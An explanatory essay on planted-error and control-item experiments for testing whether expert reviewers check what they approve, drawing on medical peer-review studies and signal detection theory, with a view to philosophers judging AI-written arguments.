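# Planted errors and control items as tests of whether expert reviewers check what they approve

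## What an expert's approval shows, and how a planted error tests it

A planted error is a flaw that experimenters put into a text before they give it to reviewers. Because they know where the flaw is, they can see who finds it. They also collect verdicts on control items, which are texts whose quality or origin the experimenters know, and compare the two sets of verdicts to estimate how far approval depends on checking. Editors of medical journals tested their own reviewers this way in the 1990s, and researchers have since tried versions of the method on physicians and on AI systems that review papers. The method would also suit a newer group of reviewers, philosophers who judge arguments written by AI systems.

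Suppose a philosopher reads six pages defending the view that a promise binds even when it rests on a false belief. She thinks the argument works and says so. Perhaps she tested each inference and looked for counterexamples. Perhaps the prose was so easy to follow that no step felt doubtful, or she had heard that the system that wrote them was good at philosophy and gave it the benefit of the doubt. Her endorsement reads the same in all of these cases, and she may not know which one happened.

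Philosophers have begun to notice the problem in their own reading. Eric Schwitzgebel, in remarks reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, contrasts "nodding along" while reading with the effort of producing a text oneself. A commenter there, after struggling with hard passages in AI drafts, realised how much they had always trusted that a human author's difficult passages would make sense. That trust is often reasonable. Schwitzgebel argues that an expert's authorship is evidence that a text deserves attention even if an AI system could have produced the same words, and readers with little time need such evidence. But an approval based on that trust adds no evidence about whether the reasoning holds.

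In many fields, a mistaken approval eventually comes to light, for example when a bridge cracks or a drug fails. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that philosophy, and especially ethics, never gets this kind of empirical feedback. Philosophers can reach a consensus and still be wrong. Carlsmith expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them, such as which ways of influencing a person count as manipulation. He suggests, among other things, that the best human judges evaluate philosophical reasoning they could not have produced themselves. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes a possible future in which upgraded versions of current models make competent philosophical decisions. If people are to rely on either prospect, it matters how reliable an expert's approval is when there is no known right answer to check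 it against.

### Verification as a counterfactual

A reviewer verifies an argument if she works through its reasoning in a way that would have led her to withhold approval had a step failed. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage because it depends on what she would have done with a slightly different text. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, use "verification" for any activity meant to assess an AI agent's work, and they note that such activity need not establish that a result is correct. Their sense suits a study of what scientists do in practice. A philosopher could satisfy it by rereading and annotating every paragraph, even if she would have approved the argument with a broken step in it. She could also notice one sort of failure, such as a missing premise, but miss another, such as a word that changes meaning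 halfway through.

In *Experts*, the epistemologist Alvin Goldman (2001) asks when a second person's agreement should raise a layperson's confidence in what a first person has said. His simplest case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, since they would agree just as readily if the guru were wrong. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same for the guru's true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

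Put the AI system in the guru's place and the philosopher in the follower's. By Bayes' rule, the weight of her approval is then a ratio:

P(she approves, given that the argument is sound) ÷ P(she approves, given that it is flawed)

If an expert approves 80% of sound arguments and 30% of flawed ones, the ratio of the two rates is about 2.7. Someone who gave an argument a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to about 73% after learning that she approved it. If she approves both kinds equally often, the ratio is 1 and her approval should not change anyone's estimate. Her ratio can be above 1 even if she doesn't derive the conclusion from scratch. Goldman allows for a person who agrees only after hearing the first speaker's reasons, thinking of objections the speaker never considered, and finding answers to them.

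Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's argument relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general, and that the formal proof needs an illegitimate assumption. They disagree about how much weight a novice should give to the number of experts on each side of a dispute. A planted-error test needs a much weaker assumption than Goldman's principle. It assumes only that if an expert was equally likely to approve the steps whether or not they hold, the approval is no evidence that they hold for someone who already knows what the AI system concluded.

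Ordinary chatbot users can come close to a ratio of 1. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in experiments by Shaw and Nave, people who opened an AI chat followed its advice over 90% of the time when it was right and about 80% of the time when it was wrong. The ratio of these rates is little more than 1.1. The participants were not experts judging arguments in their own field, so this figure can't be used as an estimate for philosophers.

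### Why asking reviewers does not settle it

It is easy to ask reviewers whether they check, but when the question is general, nearly everyone says they do at least a little. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveyed chatbot users, and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said never and 14 said always. These responses don't show which answers people checked or whether the checks would have caught any errors.

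Experts may not describe their own reading habits accurately. *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) cites an earlier survey in which 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock then tracked the eyes of ten mathematicians, each reading a research paper they had chosen themselves for between 17 and 65 minutes. A reader counted as skimming if their focus of attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time. None of the ten did so. Inglis and Alcock note that the survey respondents may mean something slower by "skim", so that a whole hour of reading would count as one. The ten were also reading to understand, not to hunt for errors, so the mismatch is only weak evidence about how experts check papers. It is still a reason not to treat an expert's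 description of her own reading as a record of it.

A philosopher's good reasons for approving an argument do not prove that those reasons led her to approve it, since people can give fluent reasons for a verdict they never gave. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate their agreement with twelve moral statements. A paper slip hidden on the clipboard then peeled away, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed position as their own, and many argued for it coherently. Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their ratings were at the ends of the scale. They were passers-by giving opinions, however, and a philosopher assessing a text may well do better.

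Confidence is also a poor guide. Access to AI advice made Shaw and Nave's participants more confident, even when the advice led them to wrong answers, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports.

None of these methods includes a case in which a step did fail. Experimenters can create one by breaking one step of an argument, changing nothing else, and seeing whether reviewers still approve. The same philosopher cannot judge both versions independently, because reading the first will affect how she reads the second. Experimenters therefore assign versions to reviewers at random, or give each reviewer several different texts, some flawed and some sound. Both designs produce approval rates, but working out from those rates what share of reviewers checked is a separate problem.

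### The reviewer who rejects everything

A test of reviewers needs sound texts as well as flawed ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error without reading a page. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a similar example from memory research, in which a person who answers "yes, I saw this face" to all 25 faces from an earlier list scores 100% but may remember none of them. That test also needs faces that were not on the list. When reviewers judge both flawed and sound texts, there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented, for a group of reviewers who together judge 100 flawed and 100 sound texts.

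| | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed text** | Detection: 70 | Miss: 30 |
| **Sound text** | False alarm: 20 | Correct approval: 80 |

The detection rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers report, here 0.70. A reviewer who rejects a flawed text because she dislikes its topic has not detected the error, so experimenters need reviewers to say what is wrong with the text. The false alarm rate is the share of sound texts that reviewers wrongly call flawed, here 0.20. Reviewers therefore miss 0.30 of the planted errors and correctly pass 0.80 of the sound texts.

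### Sensitivity and the criterion

Averaging the two kinds of correct answer gives these reviewers a score of 75%, but that score combines how well they can tell flawed texts from sound ones with how ready they are to reject. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two.

The theory starts from the assumption that every text arouses some amount of suspicion in its reader. Flawed texts arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so a sound argument will sometimes seem fishy and a broken one will sometimes seem fine. The reader rejects a text when her suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. If suspicion follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve for each kind of text, and the two curves are equally wide, the two rates fix both the distance between the curves and the place of the threshold. The calculation uses the function z, which turns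 a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve: z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.524 + 0.842 ≈ 1.37

c = −[z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2 = −(0.524 − 0.842) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.16

The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures sensitivity. A value of 0 would mean that reviewers cannot tell flawed texts from sound ones. At 1.37, a flawed text arouses on average 1.37 standard deviations more suspicion than a sound one. Shown one of each side by side and asked to pick the flawed one, these reviewers should be right about 83% of the time. The second number, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point halfway between the two curves. At 0.16 it is slightly on the cautious side, meaning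 that these reviewers lean towards not flagging a flaw. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning, so anyone comparing studies has to check for it.

Suppose a harsher group detects 90% of planted errors but also rejects 47% of sound texts. Its d′ is about 1.36, practically the same as the first group's, while c falls to −0.60. The harsher group is no better or worse at telling good arguments from bad, but it rejects more texts. It therefore looks worse on average accuracy, at just under 72%, and much better on detection rate. Its approvals are also stronger evidence that a text is sound, because it approves 53% of sound texts and 10% of flawed ones, a ratio of 5.3 compared with 2.7 for the first group. Since d′ alone does not determine how much an approval should count, a report of such a test should give both the detection rate and the rate at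 which sound texts are rejected.

Philosophical arguments are long, so a philosopher will judge only a few. If she catches all four planted errors, her detection rate is 1, and the calculation fails because z(1) is infinite. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common fix is to replace a perfect rate on n items with (n − 0.5) ÷ n, which here is 0.875. Pooling several reviewers' results also works if the reviewers are about equally sensitive and equally strict. The assumption that the curves are equally wide is harder to defend. Simple verdicts of "flawed" or "sound" cannot test it, but ratings on a scale can, so it is worth asking reviewers how sure they are.

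### Two kinds of control

Each sound text in the table should be a sound twin, which is a copy of a flawed text with the flaw repaired. Because the two versions have the same topic, style, length and source label, only the flaw or chance can explain a difference in their rejection rates. If the experimenters used unrelated sound essays, reviewers might reject the flawed ones for being duller or more technical. Sound twins test whether reviewers can tell flawed work from sound work, but they do not show whether reviewers would have missed the same flaws regardless of whose work it was.

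To tell whether reviewers miss errors in general or only in AI-written texts, experimenters need human-authored controls that match the AI-written texts in topic, length and difficulty, again in flawed and sound versions. Suppose philosophers catch 30% of the errors in AI-written arguments. If they also catch 30% in the human-authored ones, with similar false alarm rates, they have a general weakness as reviewers that has little to do with the AI system. If they catch 60% in the human-authored ones, something about the AI texts makes flaws harder for them to catch.

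False alarms matter in this comparison too. A philosopher who distrusts AI may reject more AI-written arguments, both sound and flawed, as the harsh group did. Her higher detection rate would then come from a lower threshold for rejection rather than from closer reading. Human texts will also never match AI-written ones as exactly as a twin would, because two authors differ in more than topic and length. And a reviewer who knows or guesses a text's source may be responding to the source's reputation rather than to the prose. To separate these effects, experimenters have to vary the source label independently of the true author, so that some reviewers read an AI-written argument under a person's name.

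## Flawed manuscripts sent to medical reviewers at two journals

Planted-error tests of reviewers at two medical journals, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and the *BMJ*, were published in 1998. The reviewers were doctors and researchers who already advised the editors on what to print, so the tests measured how experts did their ordinary work.

For the *Annals* test, described in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a manuscript about a fictitious trial in which propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure, appeared to relieve migraine. They added 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent the manuscript to 262 reviewers, of whom 203 replied and 199 gave a verdict.

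| Verdict | Reviewers | Major errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% |

Reviewers who accepted the paper had reported fewer than two of its ten major errors on average, and even those who rejected it had reported fewer than four. Of all the reviewers, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The nearest equivalent of this error in philosophy would be a conclusion that does not follow from its premises.

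The reviewers did better when judged by their verdicts, since 59% rejected a paper that deserved rejection. But a manuscript with ten major errors gives even a weak checker many chances to find a reason to reject it. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of catching each error would miss all ten only about 3% of the time, but would miss the error in a paper with just one 70% of the time. The rejection rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how experts would judge a long argument with a single broken step, and the detection rate for each error is a better one.

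### The BMJ's altered papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers ...*, took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted but not yet printed, inserted eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation, and sent the altered version to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They mainly wanted to learn whether reviewers do better work when they sign their reports or don't know who wrote the paper, and found that neither change helped.

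Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* at the time, had already given the main results in an editorial, *Peer review* (1997). The 221 people who replied found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

The 16% of reviewers who missed all eight errors is somewhat more than one would expect if all the reviewers had been equally good. A reviewer with a one-in-four chance of catching each error would catch two on average and miss all eight about 10% of the time, or less often if some errors were easier to catch than others and the average stayed the same. With only 221 replies, the difference is weak evidence that some reviewers were better than others, and that some engaged very little with the paper's methods, or at least wrote nothing about them.

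Christopher Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, retells the experiment as a conversation between a journal editor and Socrates. The editor admits that a few reviewers felt tricked and wrote angry letters, and Socrates remarks that even philosophers might object to such a test. Socrates then asks whether the editor is at fault for giving a difficult job to untrained people.

The *BMJ*'s next experiment addressed that question. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) chose three published reports of randomised trials, all about ways of organising clinical work familiar in any branch of medicine. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and locations, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. They thought all three should now be rejected. They randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to three groups and asked them all to review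 the first paper, though some did not. One group then attended a full day of training, another received a self-teaching package, and the third got neither. The second paper followed two to three months after the training and the third about six months after it, each sent only to those who had reviewed the previous one.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Reviewers did worse on the minor errors, finding on average between 0.85 and 1.09 out of five, depending on the paper, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing.

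The papers differed and weaker reviewers were more likely to drop out, so the small rise from paper to paper does not show that the reviewers were learning. People who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 of its major errors. Those who went on to review at least one more found 2.67 in the first paper, which was already close to the average of 2.71 on the second.

In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, which means assigning patients to treatments in a way that could make the groups differ from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors related to the study's context. Randomisation is one of the first things anyone learns to check in a trial, so a reviewer may catch a flaw in it by going through a familiar list, without following all of the paper's reasoning.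 If philosophers work in a similar way, they may catch a named fallacy more readily than a word whose meaning changes between two pages.

### What training changed

Training slightly increased the number of major errors reviewers reported, but the effect did not last. On the second paper, reviewers who had taught themselves from the package reported an average of 3.14 major errors, those who had attended the training day 2.96, and untrained reviewers 2.13. On the third paper, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the groups' earlier scores and the number of comparisons. Even at their best, the trained groups reported fewer than half of the major errors on average. They generally spent no longer on their reviews than untrained reviewers.

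About four in five of the reviewers who received either kind of training thought their reviews would improve. On the second paper, the self-taught group scored only 0.29 points higher than the untrained group on a five-point scale of overall review quality. Before the trial, the researchers had decided that editors would care about a difference of 0.4 points.

Training had a much clearer effect on verdicts. Among untrained reviewers, 76% rejected the second paper, compared with 84% of those who had attended the training day and 92% of the self-taught group. The gap between the self-taught and untrained reviewers was similar on the third paper, which 91% and 74% of them rejected, respectively.

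The current summary of the evidence on such training is *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, published in 2023 by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. It covers ten randomised trials found in searches up to April 2022 and concludes that training may do little or nothing for the quality of peer review. Its authors have little confidence in most of the evidence. Only one trial, with 418 reviewers, provided evidence on error detection. Trained reviewers found on average 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference the review calls slight.

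These figures match the results for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial so closely that they almost certainly come from it. The Cochrane conclusion on error detection is therefore not independent evidence. It also makes the lasting effect look slightly more certain than Schroter and colleagues did. The Cochrane estimate of a 0.55-error gain has a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.90, which excludes zero, whereas the original analysis found no significant difference after adjustment.

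### Reviewers who stop at a fatal flaw

A reviewer who has already found enough flaws to reject a paper may see no point in listing the rest, so a short list of errors does not necessarily mean that the reviewer did little checking. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, made this objection in a letter to *Times Higher Education* after Smith had cited the 1998 *BMJ* experiment there. She had been one of the reviewers, unaware that the paper was part of an experiment. As she recalls, she told the editors that it had a number of fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three of the flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors, but they never asked. She is sure that many other reviewers did much the same.

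Schroter and colleagues concede that some reviewers in their own trial may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. Greenhalgh's example doesn't explain the lowest scores, because if her three fatal flaws were among the eight that the experimenters had planted, she scored above the median. But others may have stopped after one, since a single fatal flaw is enough to justify rejection.

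The reviewers' verdicts suggest that stopping early was not the main reason for short lists, though they are only a partial test. If it had been, the reviewers who rejected a paper should have had the shortest lists, since those who wanted it revised or accepted had more reason to continue and tell the authors what to fix. The opposite happened at both journals. In the migraine experiment, reviewers who accepted the paper reported less than half as many major errors as those who rejected it. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not reject a paper reported fewer errors, and that fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased randomisation.

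This does not prove that the rejecting reviewers wrote down every error they saw. Finding many errors is a reason to reject a paper, so these reviewers would tend to list more errors even if each had stopped early. Their true detection rate could be well above the 39% that Baxt and colleagues measured. Greenhalgh's objection is strong against using these experiments to estimate how many errors medical reviewers can find.

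Early stopping matters much less to the question of what an expert's approval shows, because a reviewer who stops at a fatal flaw would not then approve the paper. It can't explain why the 15 reviewers who accepted the migraine paper reported just 17% of its major errors. Fifteen reviewers are too few for a precise estimate, but many more failed to reject a paper in the *BMJ* trial. Reviewers who did not reject the first paper made up 30% of those who continued in that trial and 42% of those who dropped out.

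Some of these reviewers may have noticed flaws that they did not mention, perhaps because they thought them harmless or assumed that the editors would deal with them. Greenhalgh complains that the *BMJ* treated peer review as a technical job of spotting errors, whereas she sees it as a scholarly job of interpretation and judgement. A reviewer who agrees with her might not report a technical slip that made no difference to their opinion of the paper. That defence is stronger for minor errors than for major ones, because it is hard to see how a reviewer's judgement could favour accepting a trial whose results do not support its conclusions.

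A low detection rate also doesn't show why reviewers missed an error. A reviewer who spends two hours on a paper's methods and overlooks the biased randomisation has not verified that step, since she would have approved it either way. But she may have looked hard and lacked the skill to find the error, without deferring to anyone. The *BMJ* trial contains one small sign of deference. Some reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Schroter and colleagues say that these reviewers either assumed the papers must be good, or realised that someone had corrupted them on purpose and looked harder for errors, but don't say how many reacted in each way.

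### What the reviewers would have said about sound papers

Neither journal sent out a sound version of its flawed manuscript, so nobody knows how often the same reviewers would have rejected a good paper or complained about errors that were not there. The *BMJ* experimenters could have created a rough control by sending half of the reviewers the original papers, which the journal had accepted or which had already been published. Those papers lacked the planted errors, though they may have had faults of their own.

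The gap makes the effect of training hard to interpret. Martyn's editor says that his journal receives thousands of manuscripts a year and can publish only a small proportion, so its reviewers may well reject papers out of habit. Suppose that untrained reviewers would have rejected half of the original papers, and trained reviewers three quarters. Since 76% of untrained and 92% of trained reviewers rejected the altered version, the two groups would then have practically the same sensitivity (d′), and training would only have made reviewers harsher. Trained reviewers did name more of the planted errors, which is evidence of real improvement, but people who complain about more things will also identify more real errors by chance.

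An experiment on trial reports shows how much a test can miss without control items. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) collected 119 manuscripts as first submitted to 24 journals, and planted no errors in them. Pairs of experienced researchers then judged nine points in each manuscript. Eight were about whether the authors had fully reported something, such as the harms of the treatment or the method of randomisation, and the ninth was about whether they had changed the trial's main outcome after registering it. The pairs found 421 of the 1,071 points faulty and 650 sound.

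Chauvin and colleagues compared these judgements with the reports from the journals' own reviewers, and counted a point as flagged if any reviewer of that manuscript had raised a concern about it. They also recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. Each completed a short online course, then checked one manuscript with COBPeer, an online tool that presents questions on the nine points one at a time.

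| | Journal reviewers: faulty points flagged | Journal reviewers: sound points flagged | Newcomers with COBPeer: faulty points flagged | Newcomers with COBPeer: sound points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All nine points** | 19% | 20% | 84% | 37% |
| **Harms** | 10% | 25% | 97% | 92% |
| **Trial registration** | 11% | 12% | 89% | 5% |
| **Changed main outcome** | 11% | 2% | 61% | 23% |

The row on harms shows most clearly the danger of leaving out sound manuscripts. The newcomers flagged 69 of the 71 manuscripts that reported harms badly, but they also flagged 44 of the 48 that reported harms adequately, so their flags barely distinguished the two groups. Without the sound manuscripts, they would have looked almost perfect. They had a similar detection rate on trial registration, but there their flags did distinguish flawed manuscripts from sound ones, because they flagged only five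 of the 101 sound manuscripts.

By contrast, the journals' reviewers were as likely to query a sound point as a faulty one across all nine points, so the lack of a query was no evidence that a point was sound. The changed outcomes may have been an exception. Reviewers rarely mentioned them but were usually right when they did, though there were only six such cases.

The comparison is a harsh test of the journals' reviewers. Nobody had asked them to check these nine points, and they had the rest of the paper to think about. They could leave a point unmentioned without meaning that it was fine. They could also reasonably ask for more detail on a point that the experienced researchers considered sound, because those researchers marked a point as faulty only if the gap would obstruct someone trying to combine the trial with others.

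The newcomers had an easier task and knew they were taking part in research. Their results show that people with little experience can find many faults when a tool makes them look for each one. A reminder does not seem to be enough. Cochrane concluded from two trials that editors' emails asking reviewers to use reporting checklists probably made little or no difference to how completely authors reported their work.

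### Planted errors and natural ones

Experimenters plant errors that they know how to make and are sure they can recognise afterwards, and these may differ from the errors that authors make by accident. The *BMJ*'s test papers also contained far more errors than usual, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the journal's reviewers would not normally receive papers of such poor quality. A reviewer who finds two serious errors on the first page might read the rest more suspiciously than she would a typical submission, or she might stop looking for more.

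Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, tested readers on errors that nobody had planted. They asked 260 people in seven countries to look for discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that cannot both be true, in the tables and figures of one published report of a trial of stem cell treatment for heart failure. The report contained many discrepancies. For example, it said that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient accounts for exactly half a percentage point. It also recorded patients attending check-ups after they had died.

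The readers found only 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none. Even the discrepancy noticed most often was missed by 82% of readers. The overall detection rate is far below the rate of around 30% in the *BMJ* trial, but this doesn't show that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. Half of Cole and colleagues' readers were medical students, and the median reading time was 20 minutes among those who recorded it. Readers who had published their own research and spent at least that long still found only 11.5%. The kinds of error also differed, since a reader can spot an impossible percentage with arithmetic but needs some knowledge of how trials work to notice biased randomisation.

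Reviewers can also be expected to score low on any published paper, because errors that reviewers find easily tend to disappear before publication, and those that remain are disproportionately ones that reviewers overlook. The stem cell report had already been through peer review, and after critics complained, the journal had it re-examined and let it stand. Chauvin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using manuscripts as the journals first received them, although they included only papers that were eventually published.

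An instruction to check a paper can have little effect on how people read it, as Cole and colleagues' study also shows. When asked afterwards what they had been doing, only 30% of the readers described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Many said they had been comparing the two groups of patients or thinking about what the results might mean, which is how they would usually read a paper. A philosopher asked to look for a broken step in an argument might similarly drift into thinking about whether the conclusion is interesting or plausible.

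Natural errors have the advantage of being real, and they can matter a great deal. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compared 50 retracted trial reports with 50 matched unretracted ones and found significantly more discrepancies in the retracted reports. Many of the unretracted reports also contained discrepancies, so a discrepancy is a warning but does not prove that a trial is unreliable.

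The disadvantage of natural errors is that nobody knows how many there are. In that comparison, three scientists examined the reports. For 62% of the 479 discrepancies, only one of the three noticed the problem, which suggests that there were others that none of them found. Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies in the stem cell report after a long analysis of their own, and their readers found two more. Any detection rate for natural errors is therefore a share of the errors found so far. Researchers know the number of planted errors from the start, so some who test AI reviewers use them to estimate how many natural errors a reviewer has missed.

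## The same flawed paper with a different result or famous authors

A reviewer might miss an error because she likes a paper's result or admires its authors. Two randomised experiments at orthopaedic journals tested for these influences. In each, all the reviewers received the same invented manuscript, with five planted errors, except for one feature that had no bearing on whether the study was sound. The first experiment varied the direction of the result, and the second varied whether reviewers could see the names of two eminent surgeons. Because the experimenters assigned the versions at random, any difference between the two groups' reviews comes from that feature or from chance.

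Seth Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Washington, led both projects. His teams recorded whether each reviewer recommended publication and how many of the planted errors the reviewer reported, to see whether approval and checking changed together.

The manuscripts in the earlier medical experiments deserved rejection, but these were much better. Leopold's teams described well-run studies and added only subtle mistakes, so recommending publication was not obviously wrong. The high approval rates therefore matter less than the differences between the groups.

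### A positive result and no difference

Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, invented a trial of antibiotics for people having joint replacements or spine surgery. All the patients received a dose before the operation, and half continued on antibiotics for another 24 hours. In the positive version of the manuscript, one regimen led to fewer infections, and in the other there was no difference. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, Leopold picked a question that surgeons were still debating, so that either answer would be equally likely to affect patient care. Reviewers would then have no practical reason to prefer the positive paper.

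The team sent the manuscripts to 238 reviewers at two participating journals, *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* and the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, and 210 replied. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the no-difference version. Reviewers of the positive version also found fewer of the five errors, an average of 0.41 compared with 0.85. They gave its methods section a higher score, 8.24 compared with 7.53, although the methods sections were identical.

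Reviewers of the positive version found an average of 0.41 errors each, so at least 59% of them found none. A recommendation from reviewers of this version was almost no evidence that the paper was free of such errors. Even if they would have approved every error-free version, they would have been only 1.03 times as likely to approve a paper without the errors as one with them (1 ÷ 0.973). For the no-difference version, the ratio was at most 1.25.

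Fox News' *journal experts prefer splashy findings* reports Leopold's interpretation that reviewers were looking for reasons to endorse positive findings and reject negative ones. They may have read the no-difference paper more closely, or they may have noticed the same errors in both papers and mentioned them only when they wanted to justify a rejection. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of each group's false alarms as well as the number of errors reported.

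The reviewers can be partly defended. Someone reading that two treatments performed equally well has good reason to look for careless measurement, which can hide a real difference. A trial can also be strong enough to find a large difference but too weak to rule out a small one, which might justify a lower score for the same methods. This defence is less convincing for the invented trial, which had 3,308 patients and ample statistical power, according to Emerson and colleagues' abstract for the 2009 Peer Review Congress, a conference on research into journals.

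The abstract also gives separate results for the two journals. At the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the other. At *Clinical Orthopaedics*, the figures were 97% and 90%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Emerson and colleagues speculate that reviewers see the two journals differently. But the estimates of both differences are so imprecise that the gap between the journals could easily be due to chance.

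In contrast, Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) found that the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* accepted real submissions with positive and nonpositive results at similar rates. Both findings could be right, because real papers differ in more than their results. If surgeons submit a study that found no difference only when it is unusually good, a biased journal could still accept such studies at the same rate as positive ones. Editors may also correct for their reviewers' preferences. Richard Brand, then editor of *Clinical Orthopaedics*, told Reuters that he took particular care over recommendations to reject a well-designed study that showed no difference. Emerson and colleagues removed the first problem by giving every reviewer the same manuscript, and avoided the second by counting recommendations instead of acceptances.

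### Two eminent surgeons

Kanu Okike, who had led the study of real submissions, worked with Leopold and others on the second experiment. This time the invented paper was about communication and safety during surgery, and its supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that *Clinical Orthopaedics* sent it to reviewers between June 2014 and August 2015. The journal already let authors choose whether reviewers would see their names, so the paper would not have looked odd with or without them.

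Of the 119 reviewers, 62 saw the authors' names and 57 did not. Among those who saw the names, 87% recommended publication, compared with 68% of those who didn't. *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (Flemming, 2016) reports this difference as significant at p = 0.02. With so few reviewers, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 33 percentage points. Okike told Retraction Watch, in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities*, that reviewers who saw the names also gave scores about one point higher on a ten-point scale, and that the difference was significant in seven of eight categories.

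The team had also expected the names to make reviewers miss more errors, but found no difference. On average, reviewers in both groups caught fewer than one of the five errors.

So a positive result changed both approval and the number of errors reported, while famous names changed only approval. The simplest explanation is that the names made reviewers more generous about what they read without changing how carefully they read it. For instance, a reviewer might notice that a paragraph is vague but assume that two past presidents of the academy know what they are doing.

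The experiment compared famous names with no names, so it does not show whether fame raised approval or anonymity lowered it. A commenter on the Retraction Watch interview similarly suggested that reviewers might have judged the paper more harshly if it had named unknown authors.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper with a Nobel laureate's name, a little-known author's name or no name on it. Of the reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the little-known name. Compared with no name, the famous name therefore helped the paper and the little-known one hurt it, at least in finance. The experiment measured reviewers' verdicts, not whether they detected planted errors, so it does not show whether the names also affected checking.

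More recent observational data are consistent with an effect of names. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examined ICLR, a machine-learning conference that hides authors' names from reviewers. Some authors post their papers online before the decision, which makes them easy to identify. Among papers with equal review scores, less prestigious authors were at a disadvantage of 3.4 points if they had posted early and only 0.2 points if they had not. But authors choose whether to post, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The papers compared had equal scores, so the gap concerns what happened after reviewers had scored them.

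Showing reviewers the authors' names does not always help a paper, either. When Godlee, Gale and Martyn hid the names in their 1998 *BMJ* experiment, the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection fell by about half, the opposite of what Okike's team found. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that just reached no effect, and the experiment was not designed to test the effect of fame.

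### The floor effect

Okike's reviewers found so few errors that the names may have affected checking without the experiment revealing it. This problem, called a floor effect, occurs when scores in every group are too low to show a real difference. If reviewers find no errors in an anonymous paper, they cannot find fewer when it has a famous name on it. Okike's reviewers did find some errors, but their average was so close to zero that any drop would have been small and hard to distinguish from chance.

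Suppose famous names make reviewers find a quarter fewer errors. The table gives the approximate chances of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level, assuming every reviewer has the same chance of catching each of five errors.

| Average errors found, names hidden | Average errors found, names shown | Chance of a significant difference with 119 reviewers | Reviewers needed for an 80% chance |
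|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 13% | 1,400 |
| 0.85 | 0.64 | 31% | 440 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 87% | 100 |

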